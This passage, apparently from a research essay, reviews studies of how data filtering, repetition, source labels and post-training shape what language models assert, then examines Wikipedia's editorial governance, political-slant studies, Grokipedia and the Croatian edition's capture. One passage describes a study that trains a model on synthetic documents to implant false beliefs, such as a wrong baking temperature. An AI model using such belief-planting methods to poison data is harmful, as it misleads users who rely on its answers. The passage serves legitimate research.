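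In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) examined which people appear less often in training data after filtering. They took samples of web pages from August 2024, with about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people in each sample, and sorted the people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. They then applied two lists of offensive words, three toxic-language classifiers, and two quality classifiers.

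| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| One of the toxicity classifiers (profanity-check) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier with Wikipedia as the example | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier with Reddit-linked pages as the example | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

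*Share of mentions removed, from Stranisci and Hardmeier.*

The filters against harmful text remove mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, partly because they remove pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed. Few people would object to losing those pages, but the filters also remove sentences about actresses and singers.

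The quality classifiers remove many times more text, and they remove more mentions of men. They are poor at removing harmful text. Both kept a larger share of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful than of sentences overall. The classifier based on Wikipedia kept about nine in ten flagged sentences, compared with 85% of all sentences, and the one based on Reddit-linked pages kept 69%, compared with 55%.

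The study is limited because it can count only people who have an entry in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, and two thirds of the mentions were of Western men. It also measures who appears in the text, whereas the school and website studies measure who wrote it. A filter could easily treat the people mentioned in a text differently from the people who write it.

### The builders' reply

Builders can answer that filtering works. Li and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each, changing only the classifier's examples of good text. They scored the models on CORE, an average over 22 tests scaled so that guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%.

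| Examples of good text | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3's mix, approximately | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| ELI5 and OpenHermes 2.5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |

With better training settings, the ELI5 and OpenHermes classifier raised CORE from 39.7 to 44.1 and MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3, a big improvement for a step that only discards text. But the classifiers built on traditional trusted sources did worse on CORE than no classifier. The gap for GPT-3's mix is small and could be chance, and the researchers could do little to measure how much results vary between runs. Still, the table gives little support for the idea that text from a carefully edited source makes the best standard. It also doesn't show how much of the winning classifier's success is due to Reddit's voters, because the researchers tested their answers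 only in combination with the instruction data.

Good filtering may also reduce the need for trusted sources. In a test with smaller models, Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, code, research papers and answers from the Stack Exchange forums. The swap helped models trained on three less carefully filtered web collections, but lowered the CORE score for their own collection from 31.1 to 29.9. A builder who saw that result would have good reason to keep Wikipedia's share small.

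FineWeb-Edu's filter produced similar gains. For models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, it raised scores on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

Researchers ultimately use test results to choose between different ideas of good writing. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of only limited use for picking training data, and Penedo and colleagues chose a rating of 3 because it gave the best balance of test results. Defending a filter by its test results is a little circular, though. ARC's questions come from science exams for grades 3 to 9, and FineWeb-Edu selects pages that suit grade-school teaching, so we should expect the filter to help. People who write school exams therefore have a good deal of influence over what counts as good writing.

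FineWeb-Edu makes models worse on other kinds of text. Penedo and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The filter improved perplexity on arXiv papers from 32 to 23 but worsened it on Reddit posts from 24 to 30. Perplexity rose from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English and from 99 to 192 on tweets by white users. The filtered model is also worse at predicting text from misogynist forums, which its builders probably don't mind. The same threshold removed both kinds of text, and the instructions to Llama 3 mentioned neither.

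## How does repeated text become something a model believes?

Repeating a source in training makes a model better at predicting that source's text, with diminishing returns, but repetition alone probably doesn't make the source's claims the model's default answers. That also depends on whether other documents agree with the source, whether the model can recognise it, and what voice post-training gives the assistant.

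### What another reading adds

A model assigns a score to each possible next token. Training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model gave it. Suppose the encyclopedia article on the flooded town gives "rainfall" as the cause. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.2 the first time it trains on the article, the push is 0.8. Once the probability reaches 0.9, the push is only 0.1.

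Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the effect of repeating whole collections. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as an equal amount of fresh text. For example, a model that read 44 billion tokens four times had an error only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. They fitted this formula:

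effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant, estimated at about 15, that sets how quickly repeats lose value. The first pass counts in full, and each later pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. By this formula, three passes over the same text are worth 2.9 passes over fresh text, and seven (Olmo 3's limit for its best web pages) are worth 5.9. The total can't exceed 16, however many passes are made.

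Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text directly with fresh text, mostly in much smaller models. A token in the second pass was worth between 87% and 102% of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes with 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check ended up worse than a single pass over the same text, which the 2023 formula doesn't account for. Nearly all of these runs combined many repeats with little distinct text for the model's size.

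Both studies measure how well a model predicts new text, so they don't show how firmly it holds the claims it has read.

Models can keep learning facts for much longer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about half as much when it appeared 100 times. These counts include any wording of a fact, so they aren't the same as passes over the data. One pass over Wikipedia might include the capital of the United States a thousand times and the cause of a small town's flood once.

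Extra passes should therefore matter most for claims that few other documents make, but three readings of a rare claim may still be too few. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted paraphrased texts into the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model. Paraphrases of a text had to make up about 0.003% of that data for the model to learn its facts robustly. All of English Wikipedia made up about 73 times that share of the pool for Soofi S's first phase. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that learning can jump at a threshold that depends on the source's share of the mix and the model's size. If so, tripling a source's share could greatly improve how well a model learns claims just below the threshold and have little effect on the rest.

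### When the source itself matters

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether a label can help a model learn from a good source. One eighth of their training tokens came from "useful" biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest stood in for junk web text and described 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them. Adding the junk cut the model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of up to 20, even though the useful biographies appeared just as often as without it.

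Allen-Zhu and Li then put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, as one might add "wikipedia.org" to the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. This reduced the loss in stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. When each fact appeared 300 times, the token removed the loss, while a model trained without it stored only a third as much. The model learned during training to prioritize storing the text after the token, without being told what the token meant.

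"Useful" here only meant "repeated". The people were all invented, so the model could not have been detecting truth, and the label would presumably have worked just as well for a source that repeated the same mistakes. This suggests, though it is a guess from synthetic data, that upweighting could help a source in two ways. The model trains on it more often, and the source's recognisable features become a better sign of text worth storing.

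Ordinary training often leaves out where a text came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a model trained with each document's web address in front of its text. When a prompt began with "wikipedia.org", the model was several times less likely to produce toxic text than when the prompt had no address. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so the address was selecting among ways of writing it had already learned.

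Labels don't always help. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained labels sped up training, and *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can make a model worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt.

To test whether models learn which sources are accurate, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used a dataset of 4,000 famous people and gave them meaningless aliases. Their experiment had two stages:

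1. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, and those with the second never did.
2. They trained the same model on definitions of new aliases, again with the two tags. This time all the definitions were correct, and there were no questions to show it.

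The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions with different random choices, and it grew with model size. When the tags were right only 95% of the time, the model relied more on a false definition with the reliable tag than on a true one with the unreliable tag. A model could therefore learn the occasional mistakes of a source that is usually right.

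On one test, though, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why. They also used only toy datasets, so it isn't clear how strong the effect would be in real pretraining.

### When training documents disagree

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours the truth when documents conflict, by training models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the probability.

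A model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59% of cases when the errors were random. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, it did so in 48.8% of cases, which is about chance. Consistently replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan", gave a similar result. Consistent errors had a much stronger effect when they were more frequent. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model gave the false answer the higher probability in 72% of cases, and this rose to 90% of cases when the rule supplied 80% of the solutions.

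Krestnikov used models of up to about 3 billion parameters and makes no claims about commercial systems. But an editorial slant is more like a consistent rule than a random error. If a community always describes a dispute the same way, nothing obvious in next-token prediction would filter that out, so the community's share of the text could matter a lot.

A document's style also affects whether a model believes it. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave each of 1,000 invented people two conflicting biographies in different styles and trained Meta's LLaMA 2 7B on both equally often. The model preferred facts written in newspaper style to those in social media style 60.7% of the time, and facts in correctly spelled text to those in poorly spelled text 59.5% of the time. Another model, Pythia 6.9B, preferred newspaper style to social media style 77.3% of the time.

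Li, Cao and colleagues think models learn to prefer features of text that tend to agree with other documents. To test this, they attributed claims about people to invented newspapers and varied how many other documents supported each group of newspapers. The model showed no preference when both groups had equal support, but when one had nine times as much, the model also preferred that group's claims about other people. In the same way, the researchers could erase or reverse the model's preference for newspaper style over novel style. This suggests that Wikipedia's advantage, if it has one, depends partly on how much of the rest of the web agrees with it. Many websites copy from Wikipedia, which would increase that agreement.

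Conflicting training documents can also leave a model without a stable answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this intra-memory conflict and lists disputable facts, whose answers depend on viewpoint, as one likely cause. Surprisingly, the researchers found that a document in the prompt changed models' answers about fixed facts more easily than their answers about facts that vary.

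### Institutions against usernames

Finished assistants tend to favour institutions when sources in a prompt disagree. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. They attributed each fact to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and measured how much the attribution changed the model's answer. (They modelled the usernames on the ones that Reddit suggests, such as "GrantedMortal7505".)

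Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers and then individuals. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. But repeating the less trusted source's claim in the prompt could reverse the preference. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) similarly found that models generally give more weight to a claim attributed to a document than to one attributed to the user.

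We would expect this if models had learned from their training text that institutions are more reliable. But the prompt included both conflicting claims and their sources, while in training the two claims may be billions of tokens apart. Schuster and colleagues also tested types of source rather than real ones, so their ranking doesn't show which a model would favor if Wikipedia and a well-informed Reddit community disagreed.

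### How exposure predicts judgements

Olmo's training data are public, so researchers can count how often a name appears in them. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched all 7.4 trillion tokens for the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They then repeatedly asked two Olmo models which of two names was more popular and used the answers to rank the names.

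The larger model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.795 with the number of mentions, and the smaller model's averaged 0.737. These figures are high partly because the researchers chose the most and least mentioned names of each type from a larger sample, and those are easy to tell apart. Within each group, the larger model's correlation was lower, at 0.509 for the frequently mentioned names and 0.308 for the rare ones.

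Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Their main results don't quite show this, because they compare exposure with the judgements and with page views (0.755), but don't compare the judgements with page views.

How often training data mention something can also affect a model's answers about its other traits, such as size. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithm of a country's size and the logarithm of how often Olmo 2's training data mention it. A model could therefore often identify the larger of two countries by choosing the one its training data mention more often, but this would fail for large countries that people seldom write about.

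There is fairly good evidence that the number of mentions is connected with what a model treats as prominent. The same evidence is weaker support for the influence of Wikipedia's editors, because these counts cover the whole collection. Encyclopedias were a tiny part of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so most mentions of a well-known name must have come from elsewhere.

### Knowing a view and asserting it

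A model represents a view if it can describe the view when asked. For example, an assistant can explain what Wikipedia and Reddit users say about a dispute without adopting either position. A model asserts a view if it gives that view as the answer to a question that didn't ask what any particular source thinks, and the hypothesis about outlook concerns the views a model asserts.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the training text contains ten statements about the cause of the town's flood. Four are in an encyclopedia and blame rainfall, and six are on a forum and blame the neglected wall. The model learns both accounts. If a passage reads like the encyclopedia, the model gives "rainfall" a probability of 95%, and if it reads like the forum, 5%. A plain question about the cause doesn't indicate either source, so the answer is a blend:

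P(rainfall) = P(encyclopedia's voice) × 0.95 + P(forum's voice) × 0.05

For simplicity, we assume that each voice's probability in the base model equals its share of the readings. Three passes over the encyclopedia instead of one raise its share from 4 of 10 readings to 12 of 18.

| Invented model | Encyclopedia's voice | "Rainfall" | "The wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one pass over each source | 40% | 41% | 59% |
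| Base model, three passes over the encyclopedia | 67% | 65% | 35% |
| After post-training that favours a formal voice | 90% | 86% | 14% |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, the two extra passes change that answer from the wall to rainfall, so a moderate shift in probability completely changes what users read. But the model retains the forum's account in all three cases, and would give it if asked what people on the forum think.

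Post-training could also make the extra passes irrelevant. If it sets the encyclopedia's voice to 90% regardless of the base model, the last row is the same after one pass as after three. The extra passes determine the result if post-training only strengthens whichever voice was already ahead. Post-training could also teach the assistant to describe both accounts and say who holds them, without asserting either.

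There is some evidence that post-training changes how models treat sources. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. Two of the models shared a base, Llama 3.1 8B, but had different post-training, and their preferences among sources differed markedly. However, models with strong preferences tended to rank sources similarly, even when the models came from different companies. Khan and colleagues suggest that this may come from the web text the models share.

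An assistant may assert a claim but drop it when challenged. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore measure how deeply a model believes a claim in three ways: whether it uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to it under challenge, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements. For each of 24 false claims, they separately trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training, on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

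One false claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). The trained model applied it to related questions, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs. The models held on to most kinds of claim even when told that their training had included something false, but they more easily gave up claims that contradicted basic science. When the researchers put a claim only in the model's instructions instead of training the model on it, the model used the claim but often gave it up in a debate.

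This shows that reading documents can make fairly deep changes to what a finished assistant asserts. It doesn't show that three passes over an encyclopedia would do the same. Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents about a single claim, and found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one text. Upweighting an article repeats the same wording, so it may well have less effect than the same claim worded differently on many websites.

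## What do Wikipedia's rules and editors put into its articles?

Wikipedia's rules require articles to follow published sources, and its editors decide which sources count as reliable. Several studies have found that its articles on American politics lean mildly left, but the studies can't easily distinguish the editors' influence from that of the journalists and academics the editors cite. In the Croatian edition, a small group of administrators violated the same basic principles by keeping far-right accounts of history in the articles for about a decade.

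### How editors settle the wording

Anyone can edit most articles, and a change stays as long as nobody objects. An editor who objects can undo ("revert") it, and the two sides are then supposed to discuss it on the article's public talk page. They look for consensus on which wording best fits Wikipedia's policies, so the larger side doesn't automatically win.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a claim to have a published, independent source with a reputation for checking facts. Its neutrality policy requires editors to give each view space according to its prominence in such sources.

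Suppose an editor changes the article on the flooded town to blame the neglected flood wall, and cites the resident's blog. Another editor reverts the change because a personal blog isn't an acceptable source for a claim about the council. On the talk page, a third editor links to a regional newspaper report that the council had postponed repairs. The article might then attribute the flood to record rainfall and add what the newspaper reported about the wall. The resident may have been right from the start, but the article would have left out the wall if no journalist had written about it.

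Administrators are volunteers who can lock pages and block accounts. Serious disputes between editors can reach the Arbitration Committee, a panel elected by editors, which had 15 members in October 2025. Its decisions are binding, but it rules on how editors behaved and leaves the wording of articles to them. *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder*, Hoffman and Mehra's statistical study of its cases, found that the committee has generally kept to this limit.

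### Rating the sources

Since 2018, editors of the English edition have kept a list of ratings for sources that come up repeatedly in disputes.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal*, CNN |
| No consensus, or reliable only in some circumstances | *National Review*, *Salon* |
| Generally unreliable | *The Federalist*, *Daily Kos* |
| Deprecated (generally prohibited) | *Daily Mail*, Newsmax, Occupy Democrats |
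| Blacklisted (the software blocks links) | Infowars, Natural News |

Wikipedia editors rate the reliability of sources in public discussions, and can change the ratings. In 2010 they judged Fox News biased but generally reliable. They downgraded its coverage of politics and science in 2020, and by June 2024 they had rated it generally unreliable on those topics.

Under the neutrality policy, if editors lower an outlet's rating, views that appear mainly in that outlet get less space across Wikipedia. Both the highest-rated and lowest-rated sources include left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. But if editors downgrade more outlets on the right, articles will probably shift left even if every editor follows the rules.

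Whether that would be a bias depends on why editors downgraded the outlets. When editors banned most uses of the *Daily Mail* in 2017, supporters of the ban cited its poor fact-checking and fabricated stories. An editorial in *The Times* suggested that they simply disliked the paper's opinions. Settling this would require error rates for the outlets, which the ratings don't include.

Steinsson (2023), writing in the *American Political Science Review*, traced how English Wikipedia came to take firmer stances against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Editors' interpretations of its policies changed, and editors sympathetic to fringe views tended to leave. He found that the resulting content is perceived as having a liberal bent in American politics. This is fairly good evidence that how a community is governed can change what it writes. It also complicates the rival explanation that text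 reflects a community's members, because the rules affected who stayed.

### One dispute, from edit to ruling

In June 2024, Israeli forces freed hostages from the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza in a raid that killed many Palestinians. The dispute over how to describe it had four stages:

1. Editors wrote two articles. "2024 Nuseirat rescue operation" followed the official Israeli account, while "Nuseirat refugee camp massacre" relied on figures from the Gaza Health Ministry.
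2. An edit war broke out, with editors repeatedly undoing each other's changes, and Wikipedia restricted who could edit the articles.
3. After further discussion, editors merged them in January 2025 under the title "Nuseirat rescue and massacre".
4. That month, the Arbitration Committee closed a case about editing on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict as a whole. It barred eight editors from the topic, six of them described as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israeli.

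The committee also introduced a restriction that it can impose on individual editors, as Bri (2025) reports in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*, an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newsletter. In any 30-day period, no more than a third of a restricted editor's edits can be about the conflict. The arbitrators voted 8–6 against banning one editor outright.

The ruling changed who could take part, and the title came from the editors' own discussion. A ban doesn't remove what an editor has already written, either. ADL's *Damage Done*, an October 2026 report from the Anti-Defamation League, complains that the work of banned editors remains unreviewed. (The League is a party to this dispute. In June 2024, after a discussion among 120 editors, Wikipedia rated it generally unreliable on the conflict.)

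Editors who agree on the neutrality policy can still disagree about what it requires. In July 2024, after two months of debate, editors gave the article on allegations of genocide in Gaza the title "Gaza genocide". By November 2025, the article presented Israel's intentional destruction of the Palestinian people as fact, without attribution, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says 'Gaza genocide' page lacked neutrality* (2025). Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, objected on the talk page that the claim was highly contested. He suggested that the article open by saying that some governments and other bodies had made the accusation and others had rejected it.

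Wales has no special editorial powers. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) quotes an editor who replied that Wales "is just an editor". Many of the other editors had spent a long time weighing the evidence. Wales later told GZERO Media (2025) that Wikipedia should take a side only when its community is nearly unanimous. The policy doesn't specify how much disagreement makes a claim too contested to state as fact, so the editors who take part have to decide.

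Larry Sanger, the other co-founder, tried to change the rules more directly by proposing a project on intellectual diversity that would alter how Wikipedia represents viewpoints, religions, parties and nationalities. In June 2026, editors banned him indefinitely. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) attributes the ban to how he recruited supporters outside Wikipedia and says the proposal itself broke no rule. Bandler's *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting 'anti-bias initiative'* (2026) reports that Sanger denies this kind of recruiting and blames "mob-rule anarchy".

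### Who edits

In 2024, 80% of Wikipedia's active editors worldwide were men, 14% were women and 5% were gender diverse. A 2018 survey found a similar imbalance in the English edition, with 84.7% men and 13.6% women. Only about 20% of the English edition's biographies are about women. Some of that gap must come from the sources, because editors can't write an acceptable biography of someone nobody has written about.

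The editors' politics are harder to determine. Wales guessed in 2006 that they were slightly more liberal than the American public, reasoning that English speakers in other countries are too, but he admitted that he had no survey to support this.

*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi and colleagues, 2019) found that articles written by teams with editors from both political sides got higher quality ratings from the Wikipedia community than articles by teams of like-minded editors or moderates. The mixed teams argued more on talk pages, and the arguments led to fuller articles. Because the ratings are the community's own, the finding doesn't show that outsiders would judge these articles to be more neutral.

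### Counting partisan phrases

Greenstein and Zhu (2012) measured slant by looking for phrases that one party's members of Congress use more than the other's, such as "estate tax" for Democrats and "death tax" for Republicans. Across 28,382 articles on American politics, they found an overall lean towards Democratic phrasing, which was strongest in older articles. Revisions did little to change the slant of existing articles. The average became more balanced mainly because editors added new articles with the opposite slant.

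*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018) compared about 4,000 Wikipedia articles with *Encyclopædia Britannica*'s articles on the same subjects. Wikipedia's articles leaned more towards the Democrats, but the heavily revised ones showed less bias.

These results are somewhat hard to reconcile. Articles with many revisions tend to be about prominent subjects, which have more sources and attract a wider range of editors. So a heavily revised article could be more neutral than a neglected one even if the revisions didn't make it so. Neither result shows that more edits would improve a particular article.

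The method would also count the use of "estate tax" as a Democratic lean, even though it is the legal name of the tax and an encyclopedia would use it whatever its politics.

Krebs and colleagues (2023) compared articles on controversial topics in several encyclopedias and found no significantly greater slant in Wikipedia than in *Britannica*. Conservapedia and RationalWiki, which also have volunteer writers but pursue openly ideological aims, were less balanced than either. We would expect this if a neutrality rule works. But an encyclopedia's stated aims attract people who share them, so the volunteers' own views could also explain the difference.

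### Scoring the sentiment around names

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024) measured whether Wikipedia mentions people and institutions on the right more negatively than those on the left. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published the study.

Rozado studied 1,628 politically loaded terms, mostly names, and took most of them from existing lists to avoid cherry-picking. He found the paragraphs containing them in a 2022 copy of English Wikipedia and sampled up to about 200 per term. He had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rate each mention as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), then compared the average ratings for terms associated with the left and the right.

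Names on the right had somewhat more negative averages than names on the left. This held for American presidents, Supreme Court justices, members of Congress, governors, journalists and news outlets, and for Western prime ministers. British members of Parliament and American think tanks showed no meaningful difference. A second round of labels, for emotions, linked the right more often with anger and disgust and the left more often with joy.

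The labelling model may have political leanings of its own. Rozado notes that language models show strong ideological preferences after post-training. He tested the method on 24 terms with obvious connotations, such as "prosperity" and "Joseph Goebbels", but that test would hardly reveal a small political lean. A better check came from a simple program that he trained on Wikipedia to learn which words appear in similar contexts. It didn't involve GPT-3.5, and it also placed names on the left closer to positive words in most categories. (He found some of the same associations in an OpenAI model, though a correlation of this kind doesn't show where that model got them.)

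### Negative text can be accurate

A sentence saying that a governor went to prison for taking bribes is negative, and it may also be true. If one party's governors took more bribes, an accurate encyclopedia would describe them more negatively on average. A gap in sentiment could come from at least four places:

- what the people did;
- how journalists and academics wrote about it;
- which of those sources editors accepted;
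- how editors worded their summaries.

Only the last two are the work of Wikipedia's editors. The neutrality policy requires them to pass on the tone of the sources to some extent, since an article that balanced praise and blame for every politician would misrepresent the sources. One could isolate the editors' contribution by comparing each paragraph with the sources it cites, but Rozado didn't do this. He considered whether politicians on the right express more negative emotions themselves, but doubted it, partly because conservatives often report being happier. He calls his findings "suggestive evidence" of political bias, which seems about right.

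Editors can also make articles too positive. In a 2015 experiment, researchers added well-sourced positive and negative statements to biographies of United States senators. Editors removed the negative ones more often and faster, regardless of the senator's party. This pattern didn't appear for senators who had recently retired or died. It favours people in office, so a comparison between left and right could miss it.

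The origin of the sentiment may not matter much in training, since a model could learn to associate a name with scandal equally well from a fair article or an unfair one.

### The same politicians in two encyclopedias

Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, covers many of the same subjects as Wikipedia, but a language model writes its articles. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports that at launch Grokipedia had about 885,000 articles and no human editors or talk pages, only a box for sending suggestions. It also seems to treat sources differently from Wikipedia, which discourages relying on people's accounts of themselves. A writer in Prospect found that 23 of the 98 citations in his Grokipedia entry were to his own website, compared with 3 of 29 in his Wikipedia entry.

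Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared both encyclopedias' biographies of American politicians. They used 1,162 politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November. A classifier called Political DEBATE read each sentence and estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives, and the probability that its author supports liberals. From these they calculated:

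lean = average probability for conservatives − average probability for liberals

shift = Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean

For example, Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Wikipedia reports the signing plainly, and the classifier gives a probability of almost 0 that the author supports conservatives. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him a longstanding pro-life advocate, and the probability rises to almost 1. Both sentences can be accurate, but they frame the signing differently.

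In February, 89% of the 572 Republican biographies leaned more conservative in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, with an average shift of 0.126. Only 53% of the 590 Democratic biographies did, with an average shift of 0.001. The results for the same politicians in November were nearly identical, even though xAI had apparently rewritten part of Grokipedia between the two months.

To explain the difference between the parties, Koch and Posztos used a standard score of ideology based on votes in Congress, which was available for 1,022 of the politicians. Negative scores are liberal and positive ones conservative. In November, the shift followed this line:

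shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

The formula gives a shift of 0.18 to the right for a conservative with a score of 0.5, no shift at about −0.3, and a shift of 0.07 to the left at −0.6. The shifts of moderate and very liberal Democrats therefore cancel out, leaving the Democratic average close to zero. Lean rises about twice as steeply with ideology in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, and this also held among pairs of articles of similar length.

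Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and doesn't favour a party. This understates the general move to the right that their formula also describes, which is 0.067 for a politician in the exact middle. The move doesn't extend to biographies in general, because the average shift across all 98,013 that they could match was only 0.002.

Musk's political spending doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The average shift was 0.172 for Republicans whose races received at least $100,000 from his political action committee, and 0.156 for those in similarly contested races without its money. The two groups had only 27 and 31 politicians, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

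The classifier's main weakness is that it can't distinguish supporting a politician's views from describing them at length. Wikipedia's biographies of conservatives also read as more conservative than its biographies of liberals, which probably reflects description more than support. The differences between the encyclopedias may likewise arise because Grokipedia describes politicians' positions more fully. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. Heavy use of politicians' own websites could have the same effect, if the *Prospect* writer's entry is typical.

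The two regimes produce different text about the same people. But they differ in their authors, owners and treatment of sources, so we can't tell how much of the difference in the text comes from the rules.

### The capture of the Croatian edition

Wikipedia's language editions share a few principles, including neutrality, but each largely governs itself, writing and enforcing its own detailed policies and choosing its own administrators. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and used it to promote far-right views. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed 15 people for *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* to find out why this happened in the Croatian edition and not in the Serbian one, which faced similar threats.

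The founding editors of the Croatian edition became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation took over. For a while, one member of this group was practically the only active "bureaucrat", the role that can appoint and remove administrators. Another installed friends as administrators and put two more allies in charge of investigating fake accounts. According to an interviewee, one of those investigators later fabricated evidence. The group coordinated in private chats and used fake accounts to rig administrator elections.

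The effect on the articles was severe. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. It also gave the low death tolls claimed by known deniers the same weight as historians' estimates. (A sentiment classifier might well have scored the false description as less negative than the true one.)

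Several safeguards that existed in the Serbian edition were missing or had failed:

| Safeguard | Croatian edition | Serbian edition |
|---|---|---|
| Open recruitment of administrators | Newcomers needed personal ties to the ruling group | Early on, anyone who stayed and edited for a month could become one |
| Removing administrators | No written procedure, even in June 2021 | Written procedure, with minimum requirements for voters |
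| Limits on blocking accounts | No written policy | Written policy against using blocks as punishment |
| Outside scrutiny | Little outreach and few partnerships | An active local organisation, Wikimedia Serbia |

*From Kharazian and colleagues.*

Complaining on talk pages did not help, because administrators could block anyone who did. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the far-right bias and cited a policy against hate speech. Outside help was also slow to come, because the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, rarely intervenes in an edition's affairs.

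Volunteers did most of the work of ending it. By 2020, their efforts had gotten many of the administrators removed and the worst offenders banned. The Foundation published its own assessment afterward, in 2021. The new administrators began writing the missing rules, but the blocking policy was still a proposal in October 2022.

Kharazian and colleagues attribute the capture to a combination of a large audience receptive to nationalist history, a closed leadership, and a reliance on personal relationships over formal rules. That is plausible, but they looked for causes after the outcome was known, in two editions that also differed in other ways. The Serbian edition had more editors, and interviewees described them as evenly split between liberals and the right. It also had some slant, since an early version of its article on the Srebrenica massacre played down the killings.

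The case is strong evidence that we can't reliably infer an edition's content from its stated principles. It also shows that the date of a copy matters when training a model on it. A 2018 copy of the Croatian edition would still contain the old account of Jasenovac, even if today's article differs.

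## Does training on edited text change a model's outlook?

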